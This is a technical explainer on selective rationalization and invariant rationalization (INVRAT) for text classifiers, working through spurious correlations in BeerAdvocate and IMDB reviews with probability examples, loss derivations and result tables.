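# Invariant and causal rationalization against spurious correlations

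## Selecting part of the input before predicting, and why spurious features get selected

Rationalization is a way of building a classifier so that a person can see which part of the input each prediction is based on. An ordinary neural classifier reads a whole text and outputs a label, and people can check little of its internal computation. A rationalizing model uses two networks. The selector picks out a small part of the text, called the rationale, and the predictor reads only the rationale and outputs the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and later papers call the basic version RNP. Researchers have since applied the design to images and graphs.

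Selecting a rationale can make predictions more robust as well as help explain them. If the rationale contains only the words that determine the label, called causal features, changes to the rest of the text should not affect the predictions. But many other words, called spurious features, predict the label without determining it, and a selector trained only for accuracy often picks them.

### One beer review

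*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer. The reviewer describes the golden color and whitish head, then the smell ("earthy aromas, grass and some lemon peel"), then the palate, which the reviewer finds much like the aroma, and closes with an overall verdict. The whole review is favorable. The reviewer also gave the smell a positive score, which the model has to predict from the text.

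Write the review as X = (x₁, …, x_N), with one vector per word. The selector reads all of X and outputs a mask m = (m₁, …, m_N) of zeros and ones. The rationale is the entry-by-entry product

Z = m ⊙ X

so a word with mₜ = 1 keeps its vector and a word with mₜ = 0 becomes a vector of zeros. Suppose the mask is one on the smell sentence and zero everywhere else. The predictor then receives the smell sentence surrounded by blanks and outputs its guess Ŷ, here "positive". Nobody marks the right words for the selector in advance: Lei and colleagues train on texts and ratings alone, because in most applications there are no annotated rationales to train on.

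### The maximum mutual information criterion

Without marked words to copy, the selector needs some other standard for a good choice. The usual one is maximum mutual information (MMI). The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone reads anything, and H(Y | Z) measures the uncertainty left after reading the rationale. Mutual information I(Y; Z) is the difference between them, or how much the rationale tells about the label. The criterion is

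max I(Y; Z) = max [H(Y) − H(Y | Z)], over masks m in S, with Z = m ⊙ X

where S is the set of masks that are short and unbroken enough for a person to read.

Nobody can compute H(Y | Z) directly for real text, so training goes through the predictor's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, spell out why this works. Cross-entropy equals H(Y | Z) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the predictor's, and that divergence, a measure of mismatch, is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The best possible predictor therefore has a loss of exactly H(Y | Z). Since H(Y) depends only on the dataset, lowering the loss amounts to raising the mutual information, and the whole model trains on one objective:

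min over θₛ, θₚ of H_c(Y, Ŷ | Z), with Z = selector(X; θₛ) and Ŷ = predictor(Z; θₚ)

The equivalence holds only when the predictor is optimal for whatever the selector currently passes to it. Early in training the predictor is not yet optimal, which causes much of the trouble.

A length limit is also necessary, because the full text never tells less about the label than a part of it does, and a selector free to keep everything would have no reason to drop anything. Lei and colleagues, who predicted numerical ratings and so used squared error in place of cross-entropy, added two penalties:

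Ω(m) = λ₁ ‖m‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term (sparsity) counts the selected words. The λ₂ term (continuity) counts the places where the mask switches between zero and one, so ten consecutive words in the middle of a review produce two switches and ten scattered words produce twenty. Chang and colleagues replace the plain word count with |‖m‖₁/N − α|, the distance between the fraction of words selected and a target α, which also penalizes rationales that are too short. For beer reviews, they replace the penalties with a hard limit. The selector scores every position, and the rationale is a single run of fixed length starting at the highest-scoring position.

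A mask of zeros and ones has no useful derivative, so Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks per text and weighted the gradient of each mask's log-probability by the loss that mask produced. Later models pass the gradient through a continuous substitute for the mask. For example, Liu and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax samples, and *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) uses the HardKuma distribution. Chang and colleagues use the straight-through method, which keeps the hard mask for the prediction and uses the gradient of a softmax for the update.

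### What the bottleneck guarantees

A select-then-predict model sets the unselected words to zero before the predictor runs, which guarantees that the predictor uses only the selected words. Explanations produced by a separate procedure for a finished classifier lack this guarantee, so they can be convincing without matching what the classifier did. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the purpose of the two-part structure as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues calls this property "certification of exclusion."

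The guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector still reads the whole input, so its choice of words can hint at the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) find that the selector can create such correlations even in clean datasets.

The larger gap is that a rationale can be faithful and still be wrong. Suppose the selector gives the predictor the gueuze reviewer's sentence about palate, and the predictor answers "positive" for smell. The answer is correct and the rationale accurately shows what the predictor read, but the palate isn't why the reviewer liked the smell. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, in which the label concerned a wheat beer's appearance. The review described a yellow beer with orange notes and a quickly vanishing head, but RNP selected the remarks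 about taste and still correctly predicted "positive". The accuracy figure wouldn't reveal the problem, at least until the model was given a beer that tasted good and looked bad.

### How a taste comment predicts a smell label

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to what it directly affects, helps explain why comments on a beer's taste predict its smell label. In the graph that Liu and colleagues drew in 2023, the comment on smell, S, determines the smell label, Y (S → Y), while the comment on taste, T, has no arrow to Y. Both comments depend on how good the beer is, U, which the dataset doesn't record. For instance, a reputable brand tends to make beer that both smells and tastes good. A hidden common cause like U is called a confounder. It opens the path T ← U → S → Y, which is called a backdoor path because it leaves T backwards through one of T's causes. This path makes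 T and Y correlated even though T has no effect on Y.

Suppose each of the four variables is either 1 (good or positive) or 0, half of all beers are good, and each of the three links holds with probability 0.9. A good beer then gets a positive taste comment nine times in ten, a bad beer gets a negative one nine times in ten, and the other two links work the same way. Now suppose we read only the taste comment, and it is positive.

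1. Half of all taste comments are positive, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule the beer is good with probability (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9.
2. The smell comment is positive if the beer is good and the link holds, or if the beer is bad and the link fails: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
3. The smell label is positive if it follows a positive smell comment or departs from a negative one: 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

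So a predictor that reads only the taste comment gets the smell label right about three times in four. But changing the taste comment from praise to complaint, with the rest of the review left alone, would not change the smell label. Once the smell comment is known, the taste comment also adds no information about the label, because the label agrees with the smell comment 90% of the time whatever the taste comment is.

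In the same example, the smell comment carries about 0.53 bits of information about the label, the taste comment about 0.20 bits, and a remark about the bottle none. If the length limit allows only one comment, maximizing mutual information exactly would select the smell comment. Why, then, does RNP end up selecting the taste comment?

In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues explain this by ordering the losses. The causal text has the lowest loss, spurious text has an equal or higher one, and noise has the highest. An untrained selector may well start on noise. From there, a step toward either the smell comment or the taste comment lowers the loss, so gradient descent can take either. If it goes toward taste, the predictor is trained on taste comments and gets good at them. Switching to smell would then raise the loss for a while, because the predictor has not learned to use smell comments,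 so the selector keeps choosing taste. This is a local optimum, a choice that no small change improves although a better one exists. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyzes how the two networks keep each other at such an optimum, a problem it calls interlocking.

On this account, the criterion is sound but the search for its maximum fails. Chang and colleagues construct a case in which the criterion itself doesn't help. The smell comment agrees with the smell label with probability 0.9. The overall verdict, which the smell score influences, also agrees with the label with probability 0.9. The palate comment matches the other two when they agree and is decided by a coin flip when they don't. Given a positive label, the smell comment and the verdict are both positive with probability 0.81 and disagree with probability 0.18, so the palate comment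 is positive with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. All three sentences predict the label equally well, so even a perfect optimizer would have no basis for choosing the one about smell. Real reviews presumably fall between the two examples, with a causal sentence that predicts a little better and a training process that may not find it.

More data of the same kind would not break such a tie, but data collected under different conditions might. An environment is a part of the data, or a condition of its collection, in which the inputs are distributed differently but the causal link to the label stays the same. Chang and colleagues suggest the brand of beer as an example. Some brands do better on looks and others on palate, so how well a palate comment predicts smell varies by brand, while a smell comment means the same thing for every brand. Their invariance constraint requires that the environment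 add no information about the label once the rationale is known.

They also tested plain RNP on a spurious feature they had planted themselves. They split the 25,000 IMDB training movie reviews into two halves and added a comma or a period at the start of each sentence, so that the mark matched the review's label with probability 0.9 in one half and 0.7 in the other. In the test reviews they cut the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.3, which reversed the correlation. RNP selected the planted punctuation in 78.24% of the test reviews. Its accuracy there was 72.25%, against 78.90% on validation reviews in which the marks carried no information about the label. A comma is much easier to learn than an opinion about a film, so the 78% probably overstates how often RNP selects spurious features that occur naturally. The experiment does show that the selector will pick a meaningless feature when one is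 available and helps predict the label in training.

### The BeerAdvocate reviews

Most experiments on rationalizing text use the same collection of beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Lei and colleagues describe it as about 1.5 million reviews, averaging 145 words, with ratings from 0 to 5 stars for appearance, smell (also called aroma), palate, taste and the beer overall. Predicting each aspect's rating is a separate task. In 994 of the reviews, human annotators marked which aspect each sentence discusses. Researchers use these annotations only for evaluation. Precision is the share of selected words that lie inside the annotated text, recall is the share of annotated text that the model selected, and F1 is their harmonic mean. This overlap with the annotations is the field's standard measure of rationale quality, but it doesn't show how the model would perform on changed data.

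The ratings of different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5%, and the highest, between taste and the overall score, is 79.1%. Lei and colleagues expected these correlations to confuse the model, so they removed much of the correlation beforehand. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four, then kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. That left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall score was still above 50% after the filtering.

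Since then, papers on spurious features have mostly trained on the original, correlated reviews, while papers on other problems have used the decorrelated subset. Most of these papers also turn the ratings into two classes. Chang and colleagues, for example, count a normalized rating of 0.4 or less as negative and anything above 0.6 as positive. For the appearance aspect, Liu and colleagues list 202,385 positive and 12,897 negative training reviews in the original, and 16,891 of each in the decorrelated subset. Both versions share one annotated test set, which has 923 positive reviews and only 13 negative ones for appearance.

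The version of the data a model trains on seems to matter a great deal. On the decorrelated subset, Lei and colleagues reached a precision of 96.3% for appearance while selecting 14% of the words, and the HardKuma model later reached 98.1% with 13%. Chang and colleagues instead trained RNP on the reviews whose aspects were most strongly correlated, with a rationale of ten words. Precision for appearance was only 13.51%, but the predictor still classified 75.20% of the validation reviews correctly. The results aren't directly comparable, because Chang and colleagues had only 10,000 training reviews, used a different network, and forced the selection into a single run of words. But those differences alone probably don't explain a drop from 96% to 14%, which fits what Lei and colleagues feared when they filtered the data.

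## Requiring the same predictor to be optimal in every environment

Chang and colleagues built their method, INVRAT (invariant rationalization), around the invariance constraint. The idea comes from a paper on classifiers in general, *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019). Their opening example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by recognizing the landscape, but it then fails on a cow photographed on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. Cows and grass go together in both countries, but more closely in the second, whereas cows have the same shape in both. Researchers normally shuffle all their training data together, which would destroy this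 evidence that grass is the wrong thing to rely on.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the environments apart and look for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in all of them. Let Φ be the function that turns an input into its representation, w the classifier that reads the representation, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

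min over Φ, w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also be the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment e separately

The constraint requires a representation's best classifier to be the same in every environment. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) restates this principle and compares it with how people settle factual questions: we would believe that Berlin is the capital of France only if friends, newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all told us so.

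A small regression from the IRM paper illustrates this. A cause X₁ has variance σ², the target is Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and an effect of the target is X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. The environment sets σ², which is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½), or about 0.952 and 0.976. When the regression includes both variables, the coefficient on X₂ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and the coefficient on X₁ is close to zero. An ordinary fit to the pooled data therefore relies on the effect, because X₂ is a much less noisy copy of Y than X₁ is. This works until something changes how X₂ is generated. If a new environment fixed X₂ at one million, the fit would be wrong by more than 900,000, while the regression on X₁ would be as accurate as before.

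### The constraint on the rationale

In IRM the representation can be any function of the input. Chang and colleagues restrict it to a mask, so that the representation is the rationale Z. With a binary label and cross-entropy loss, the best possible predictor outputs P(Y = 1 | Z), and one predictor can be best in every environment only if that probability is the same in every environment. This gives INVRAT's objective:

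max I(Y; Z) over masks m in S, subject to Z = m ⊙ X and Y ⊥ E | Z

The expression Y ⊥ E | Z means that the label Y is independent of the environment E given the rationale Z. Without this constraint, the objective is the MMI criterion. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021), which follows earlier work including INVRAT, calls the solution of this kind of problem the maximal invariant predictor. The predictor must be maximal as well as invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that, in their example, a regression on no features is invariant but useless.

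The constraint can break the three-way tie from the previous section, where a smell comment (X₁), an overall verdict (X₂) and a palate comment (X₃) each matched the smell label with probability 0.9. The smell comment influences the label, the label influences the verdict, and the palate comment depends on the smell comment and the verdict. In the first environment, half of all smell comments are positive. Chang and colleagues add a second environment in which 60% are positive, and change nothing else.

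In the second environment, the label is positive with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Suppose we read only the verdict.

1. The label and the verdict are both positive with probability 0.58 × 0.9 = 0.522.
2. The label is negative and the verdict positive with probability 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.042.
3. A positive verdict therefore means a positive label with probability 0.522 / (0.522 + 0.042) ≈ 0.926.
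4. By the same steps, a negative verdict means a negative label with probability 0.378 / (0.378 + 0.058) ≈ 0.867.

For the palate comment the two probabilities come to 0.531 / 0.582 ≈ 0.912 and 0.369 / 0.418 ≈ 0.883.

| Text in the rationale | First environment, positive / negative | Second environment, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, smell comment | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.900 / 0.900 |
| X₂, overall verdict | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.926 / 0.867 |
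| X₃, palate comment | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.912 / 0.883 |

The label's probability given the verdict changes between environments because the verdict is an effect of the label. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how common positive labels are, and their share rose from 50% to 58%. The label's probability given the smell comment stays the same because the example defines it directly and the environment does not affect it. Of the three single comments, only the smell comment, X₁, satisfies the constraint.

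The constraint applies to the relationship between rationale and label, so the rationale's own distribution can differ between environments. Some domain adaptation methods require their representations to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize them for this because the distribution of a true cause may well change from one environment to the next. In the beer example, such a method would reject the smell comment, the one text worth keeping, because it is positive 50% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other.

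With a finite set of environments, predictors other than the causal one may also be invariant, as Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. In the beer example, the smell comment and the verdict together form such a predictor. The pair satisfies the constraint because the probability of the label given both depends only on how the label follows the smell comment and how the verdict follows the label, and neither link differs between the two environments. The pair is also more informative than the smell comment alone, leaving 0.258 bits of uncertainty about the label in the first environment rather than 0.469 (own arithmetic). If the length limit allows both comments, the criterion as written selects both.

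Statisticians call what it finds the stable blanket. The Markov blanket of the label Y is the set of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, which together contain all the information that the variables hold about Y. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) defines the stable blanket as what remains of the Markov blanket after removing the variables that make prediction unstable across environments. An effect of Y stays in the stable blanket if no environment disturbs it. The paper treats the stable blanket as a proxy for the causes of Y, and a good one only when the environments differ in enough informative ways. INVRAT therefore needs environments that vary the spurious features themselves. If brands also differed in how closely the verdict follows the smell score, the pair would fail the constraint and only the smell comment would pass.

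The verdict is wrong as an explanation of the smell score, but keeping a stable effect like this may help prediction. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) proves that the stable blanket is never worse than the causes alone, as long as the test environments leave the same effects undisturbed.

### Two predictors in place of a constraint

Nobody can check Y ⊥ E | Z directly on a collection of reviews, since most rationales occur only once. Chang and colleagues rewrite it as a statement about uncertainty:

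Y ⊥ E | Z if and only if H(Y | Z) = H(Y | Z, E)

H(Y | Z, E) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the rationale and the review's environment are known. Extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(Y | Z, E) is never larger than H(Y | Z), and the constraint holds exactly when the gap between them is zero. Each entropy is the lowest cross-entropy loss that a predictor given the same inputs can reach, so the difference in loss between two trained predictors, one given Z and the other given both Z and E, estimates the gap.

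INVRAT accordingly adds a third network to RNP's selector g and predictor fᵢ. The new network, the environment-aware predictor fₑ, reads the same rationale as fᵢ but receives the environment as an additional input, so Chang and colleagues call fᵢ the environment-agnostic predictor. Writing Lᵢ and Lₑ for the losses of the two predictors, the selector minimizes

Lᵢ + λ h(Lᵢ − Lₑ)

The number λ sets how heavily a gap is penalized. The function h is convex and increasing, and Chang and colleagues suggest either h(t) = t or the ReLU function, which equals t when t is positive and zero otherwise. The choice matters when fₑ has not yet learned enough and has a higher loss than fᵢ. In that case, h(t) = t rewards the selector for choosing text that fₑ handles badly, while ReLU makes the penalty zero.

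All three networks train together, by alternating updates:

min over g, fᵢ, max over fₑ, of Lᵢ(g, fᵢ) + λ h(Lᵢ(g, fᵢ) − Lₑ(g, fₑ))

Each predictor is trained to lower its own loss on the selector's current rationales. For fₑ, this amounts to maximizing the whole expression, because a lower Lₑ widens the gap. The selector cooperates with fᵢ and competes with fₑ. Suppose the selector is choosing palate comments, and the environments are two brands. Then fₑ learns to give palate comments more weight for one brand than for the other, its loss falls below that of fᵢ, and the penalty rises. The selector can reduce the penalty by choosing text for which knowing the brand doesn't improve the prediction. After training, only the selector and fᵢ are needed, so new reviews don't need environment labels.

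IRM has the same difficulty with its constraint, since checking whether w is optimal in an environment means solving an optimization problem inside another one. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Ahuja and colleagues also turned IRM into a game, in which every environment has its own classifier and the prediction is the average of all the classifiers. Each environment in turn adjusts its classifier to lower its own loss. They prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors, for any class of classifiers that is closed under addition and scaling. In INVRAT, by contrast, the players are the selector and the two predictors, and the environment is only an input to one of the predictors.

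Chang and colleagues justify their game by showing that it is a Lagrangian form of the constrained problem. The argument assumes that both predictors reach their lowest possible loss. If fₑ is too small or has trained too little, it will fail to capture differences between environments, so the measured gap will be near zero and a spurious rationale will not be penalized. A fixed λ also allows some violation of the constraint if the improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty.

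The beer example shows how small these quantities can be. Pool the two environments in equal parts and calculate the losses that perfect predictors would reach (own arithmetic):

| Text in the rationale | Lᵢ (bits) | Gap Lᵢ − Lₑ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, smell comment | 0.4690 | 0 |
| X₂, overall verdict | 0.4673 | 0.0017 |
| X₃, palate comment | 0.4686 | 0.0004 |

On the pooled data, the MMI criterion no longer scores the three comments equally and ranks the cause last by a tiny margin. The penalty puts the cause first as long as λ is at least about 1, so the method works on this example if the networks can measure such small differences in loss. But random variation alone would produce a measured gap of about 0.0014 bits in a sample of 1,000 reviews. Chang and colleagues write that the small change in P(X₁) "suffices to expose" the other two comments. This is true of the exact probabilities,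 but exposing them with real data would take many thousands of reviews, or environments that differ more.

### The worst-case theorem

Satisfying the constraint is only worthwhile if invariant rationales do better on new data. Chang and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for a test environment about which nothing is known in advance. They assume that there are enough training data, that the predictor does not receive the environment as input, that it is flexible enough to represent the right probabilities, and that training reaches the global optimum. Under these assumptions, the predictor outputs exactly the P(Y | Z) of the training data. Its test loss is then the cross-entropy between the label probabilities in the test environment and those it learned.

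Now let an adversary design the test environment. The adversary may choose how X₁ is distributed, how X₂ depends on X₁ and Y, and how X₃ depends on X₁ and X₂. The adversary may not change P(Y | X₁). The theorem states that, among all subsets of the three variables, the rationale Z = X₁ has the lowest worst-case loss:

Z = X₁ attains min over Z of max over test environments of L_test(Z)

In the proof, the adversary can make X₂ and X₃ noise unrelated to anything else, whatever Z contains, so that only X₁ carries information about the label. The loss of any rationale is then at least H(Y | X₁), the uncertainty that remains after reading X₁. A predictor trained on X₁ has exactly this loss, because P(Y | X₁) is the same in the test environment as in training and the predictor doesn't use X₂ or X₃. The argument holds for every distribution of X₁, including the worst one.

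In the beer example, a predictor trained on the smell comment has a loss of 0.469 bits in every environment the adversary can design. A predictor trained on the verdict has the same loss in training, but its loss rises to 3.32 bits if the adversary makes every verdict contradict its label. Reading both comments gives a loss of 0.258 bits in the first training environment and up to 1.54 bits in the worst test environment (own arithmetic). Using the verdict as well as the smell comment therefore assumes that verdicts will stay related to labels as they were in training, and the theorem is about someone who refuses to make any such assumption. If the assumption holds, ignoring the verdict raises the loss by 0.211 bits per review. Arjovsky and colleagues define their goal in the same cautious way, as the highest loss over all possible environments, including one in which the Sun is switched off.

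Nearly every step of the proof depends on the assumed graph. The graph must have no arrow from the environment to the label. If reviewers on another website gave lower smell scores for the same descriptions, P(Y | X₁) would change, the last step of the proof would fail, and even a predictor that uses the smell comment could do badly. The graph also assumes that the direct causes of the label form one part of the text, that the mask can pick out that part, and that everything else can vary freely. A review whose only remark about smell is "similar to the taste" does not divide this way.

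The theorem is also limited to comparing how safe rationales are, with a single training environment. It does not cover how a selector could recognize X₁. The invariance constraint serves that purpose and needs at least two environments. The theorem also does not establish whether alternating gradient updates will find the optimum that the fourth assumption takes for granted. Chang and colleagues report that they trained from several random starting points to avoid poor local optima.

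### The planted punctuation

Chang and colleagues tested INVRAT on the movie reviews with planted commas and periods, treating the two halves of the training data as two environments. The planted mark agrees with the label 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. It agrees only half the time in the validation reviews and usually disagrees in the test reviews. Only the training reviews have environment labels. The mark corresponds to X₂ in the graph because its distribution depends on the label. The preprint describes a mark at the start of every sentence, while the version published at ICML 2020 describes a single mark at the start of each review. The scores for RNP and INVRAT did not change between versions.

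The published version also includes a full-text classifier:

| Model | Test reviews with the mark selected | Test accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text classifier | 100% (reads everything) | 78.00% | 82.90% |
| RNP | 78.24% | 72.25% | 78.90% |
| INVRAT | 0.00% | 87.05% | 86.65% |

INVRAT never selected the mark, the only thing that differs between the validation and test reviews, so its accuracy was practically the same on both, as expected. RNP's accuracy on the test reviews was almost six percentage points lower than the full-text classifier's. Selecting a rationale therefore didn't improve robustness here until Chang and colleagues added the invariance penalty. They didn't train a full-text classifier with that penalty, so the experiment can't show how much of INVRAT's nine-point lead over the full-text classifier required a selection step.

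The result is more impressive because the penalty is so weak. One example is the published design with one mark per review, assuming the rationale contains only that mark (all calculations are this report's own).

1. The environment-agnostic predictor sees a mark that is right 80% of the time on average. Its lowest possible loss is 0.722 bits.
2. The environment-aware predictor knows whether the mark is right 90% or 70% of the time. Its lowest possible losses are 0.469 bits in one half and 0.881 bits in the other, or 0.675 on average.
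3. The gap is 0.722 − 0.675 = 0.047 bits.

The penalty for a selector that relies on the mark alone is less than λ times a twentieth of a bit. For comparison, a label that is positive half the time has one bit of uncertainty.

Selecting the mark alone is a poor strategy because the reviewer's opinion predicts the label better. The selector has more to gain from selecting both. Suppose the opinion words alone predict the right label 87% of the time, about INVRAT's accuracy, and their errors are independent of the mark. Adding the mark then lowers the environment-agnostic loss by 0.131 bits, from 0.557 to 0.427, but opens a gap of only 0.027 bits between that loss and the environment-aware loss. Leaving aside the length penalty, the selector will drop the mark only if λ is greater than about 5. With a smaller λ, keeping the mark would give the selector a lower objective under the game as designed,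 even though the mark violates the constraint.

The choice of λ therefore matters. Chang and colleagues set it by accuracy on the validation reviews, along with h (the number of consecutive updates for each network), the length penalties and the number of training rounds. The marks are uninformative in those reviews, so a model that relies on them scores badly and the search over settings tends to reject it. RNP was tuned on the same validation set, but it has no λ to adjust. Building a validation set in which the spurious feature carries no information requires knowing which feature is spurious. The 0% figure shows that INVRAT can exclude a planted feature when the environments are labeled, the feature's reliability differs clearly between them, and the validation data help to choose the penalty. Chang and colleagues claim that INVRAT has an advantage over several earlier methods for training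 on biased data because it doesn't require knowing the pattern of the bias in advance, which is correct for the training step.

### The correlated beer reviews

The beer reviews already contain spurious correlations between aspects, so none had to be planted. To create environments in which these correlations differ, Chang and colleagues used the same kind of regression as Lei and colleagues, predicting each aspect's rating from the others, but left out the overall score. A small prediction error means that a beer's aspect ratings follow the usual correlations. The first training environment comes from roughly the quarter of reviews with the smallest errors, and the second from the next quarter. They adjusted the cut-offs for each aspect to get enough positive and negative reviews, then sampled 5,000 reviews for each environment, half of them positive. The validation set of 2,000 reviews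 comes from the half with the largest errors, where the correlations are weakest. Because the error depends on the target rating itself, splitting the reviews this way may disturb the link between cause and label that is supposed to stay fixed.

They compared INVRAT with RNP and with a three-player model that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019. In that model, a third network is trained to predict the label from the unselected words, and the selector is trained to leave it nothing useful. The three-player model was unsuitable for the movie reviews because any planted mark left outside the rationale would help the third network, so the selector would have to include them all. All three models use the same kind of recurrent network, a bidirectional GRU with 256 hidden units. But RNP and INVRAT train the selector with the straight-through method, while the three-player model uses a policy gradient,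 which may account for some of the difference in results.

The scores are F1 against the human annotations, in percent, for rationales of 10, 20 and 30 words:

| Words | Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | RNP | 8.1 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| 10 | Three-player | 9.5 | 32.6 | 10.7 |
| 10 | INVRAT | 29.4 | 32.4 | 24.9 |
| 20 | RNP | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| 20 | Three-player | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
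| 20 | INVRAT | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |
| 30 | RNP | 29.3 | 48.0 | 24.5 |
| 30 | Three-player | 14.0 | 39.7 | 28.2 |
| 30 | INVRAT | 60.7 | 53.8 | 33.9 |

INVRAT has the highest score in eight of the nine comparisons and ties with the three-player model in the ninth, aroma with 10 words. The size of the improvement varies widely. For appearance, INVRAT more than doubles the F1 of both other models at every length, while for aroma it gains seven points over the better of them at 20 words and six at 30. RNP already selected a fair amount of the aroma text, so there was less for the penalty to correct. Keeping rationales short also limits the F1 score. The precision and recall figures imply that the annotated appearance passages average about 24 words, so even a perfect 10-word rationale would have an F1 of only about 59% (own arithmetic).

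INVRAT's palate score falls from 48.0 to 33.9 when the rationale grows from 20 words to 30. Some fall in precision is unavoidable, because the annotated palate passages are only about 16 words long. But recall also fell, from 52.75% to 46.91%. About nine of the 20 selected words were in the annotated text, compared with about eight of the 30. A longer run of words can cover less of the annotated passage only if it often starts elsewhere, so the model trained for 30 words must have selected different text in many reviews. Chang and colleagues report one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the length or the random initialization is responsible. At both lengths, more than half of the words that INVRAT selects for palate lie outside the annotated passages, even with the penalty.

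The three models differ little in accuracy. With 20-word rationales for appearance, INVRAT classifies 81.30% of the validation reviews correctly, RNP 77.70% and the three-player model 82.56%. The three-player model is the most accurate even though its rationales have a precision of only 15.63%, against 58.03% for INVRAT. It is also slightly more accurate than INVRAT for aroma at the same length. This is some evidence against the view that causal rationales make predictions robust, because the validation reviews come from the half of the data in which other aspects should be the least reliable guides to the target. Some correlation between aspects probably remains in that half, and the three-player selector, which reads the whole review, may also signal the label through its choice of words. The figures are inconclusive, especially as Chang and colleagues used the same validation set to choose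 each model's settings and reported no accuracy on a separate beer test set.

In another test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a rationale with the rest of the review blocked out and guessed which aspect it was about. The rationales came from 400 held-out reviews for each aspect, and from all three models at all three lengths. In every case, workers guessed correctly most often with INVRAT's rationales. The aspects were weakly correlated in these reviews, unlike in the training reviews, so the selector's preference for the right aspect carried over to a different kind of data. However, identifying the aspect is close to what the annotations already measure. The workers did not predict ratings, so the test does not show whether the predictor would stay accurate on those reviews.

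## Where environments come from and when invariance penalties fail

INVRAT depends on how its environments differ. If they don't differ, the penalty is zero for every rationale and the method reduces to RNP. If they differ in the wrong way, the method can penalize the causal text. Arjovsky and colleagues warn about both problems. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't expose spurious correlations. Splitting on an arbitrary variable produces different halves, but it may create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the method relies on.

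Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, turn this into two conditions for a model that selects features with a mask. Write X_v for the causal features, X_s for any one spurious feature and E for the environment:

1. H(Y | X_v, E) = H(Y | X_v). Once the causal features are known, the environment adds nothing about the label.
2. H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, E) ≥ C for some C > 0. Every spurious feature has a link to the label that changes in at least one available split of the data.

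They prove that, under certain assumptions, a penalty much like INVRAT's then selects exactly the causal features for a suitable λ. They also prove that both conditions are necessary, since the best mask leaves out a causal feature if the first fails and includes a spurious one if the second fails.

One assumption of the theorem is that a spurious feature's penalty never vanishes when the mask adds another feature. The verdict in the beer example breaks this assumption because it violates the invariance constraint on its own but satisfies it together with the smell comment. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that example.

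### The beer reviews, tested against these conditions

Chang and colleagues split the beer reviews by how well the other aspects' ratings predict the target rating. The split therefore requires labels for the features that the rationale is supposed to exclude. BeerAdvocate collects these ratings, but the split would be impossible for a website that asks only for a smell score. Although the method doesn't require anyone to mark the sentences about palate, someone has to know that the other aspects are the source of the spurious correlations.

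The split also uses the target rating. Lin and colleagues prove that environments computed from the label, or from both the input and the label, violate the first condition. The earlier example with a hidden beer quality, in which each link holds with probability 0.9, shows how. Suppose the taste rating always matches the taste comment, and that one environment contains the reviews whose taste and smell ratings agree while the other contains the rest (own arithmetic).

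1. As before, the two ratings agree in 75.6% of reviews. In 0.82 × 0.9 = 73.8% of reviews, they agree and the label also follows the smell comment.
2. In the first environment, the label therefore follows the smell comment in 0.738 / 0.756 ≈ 97.6% of reviews.
3. In the second, it does so in only 0.162 / 0.244 ≈ 66.4%.

The smell comment now has an entropy gap of 0.12 bits, although reviewers score smell the same way as before. The taste comment's gap is much larger, at 0.80 bits, so the penalty still favors smell. The real split is also milder, since both training environments come from the half of the reviews with the smaller errors. The beer environments probably help more than they hurt, but they don't satisfy the condition the theory requires.

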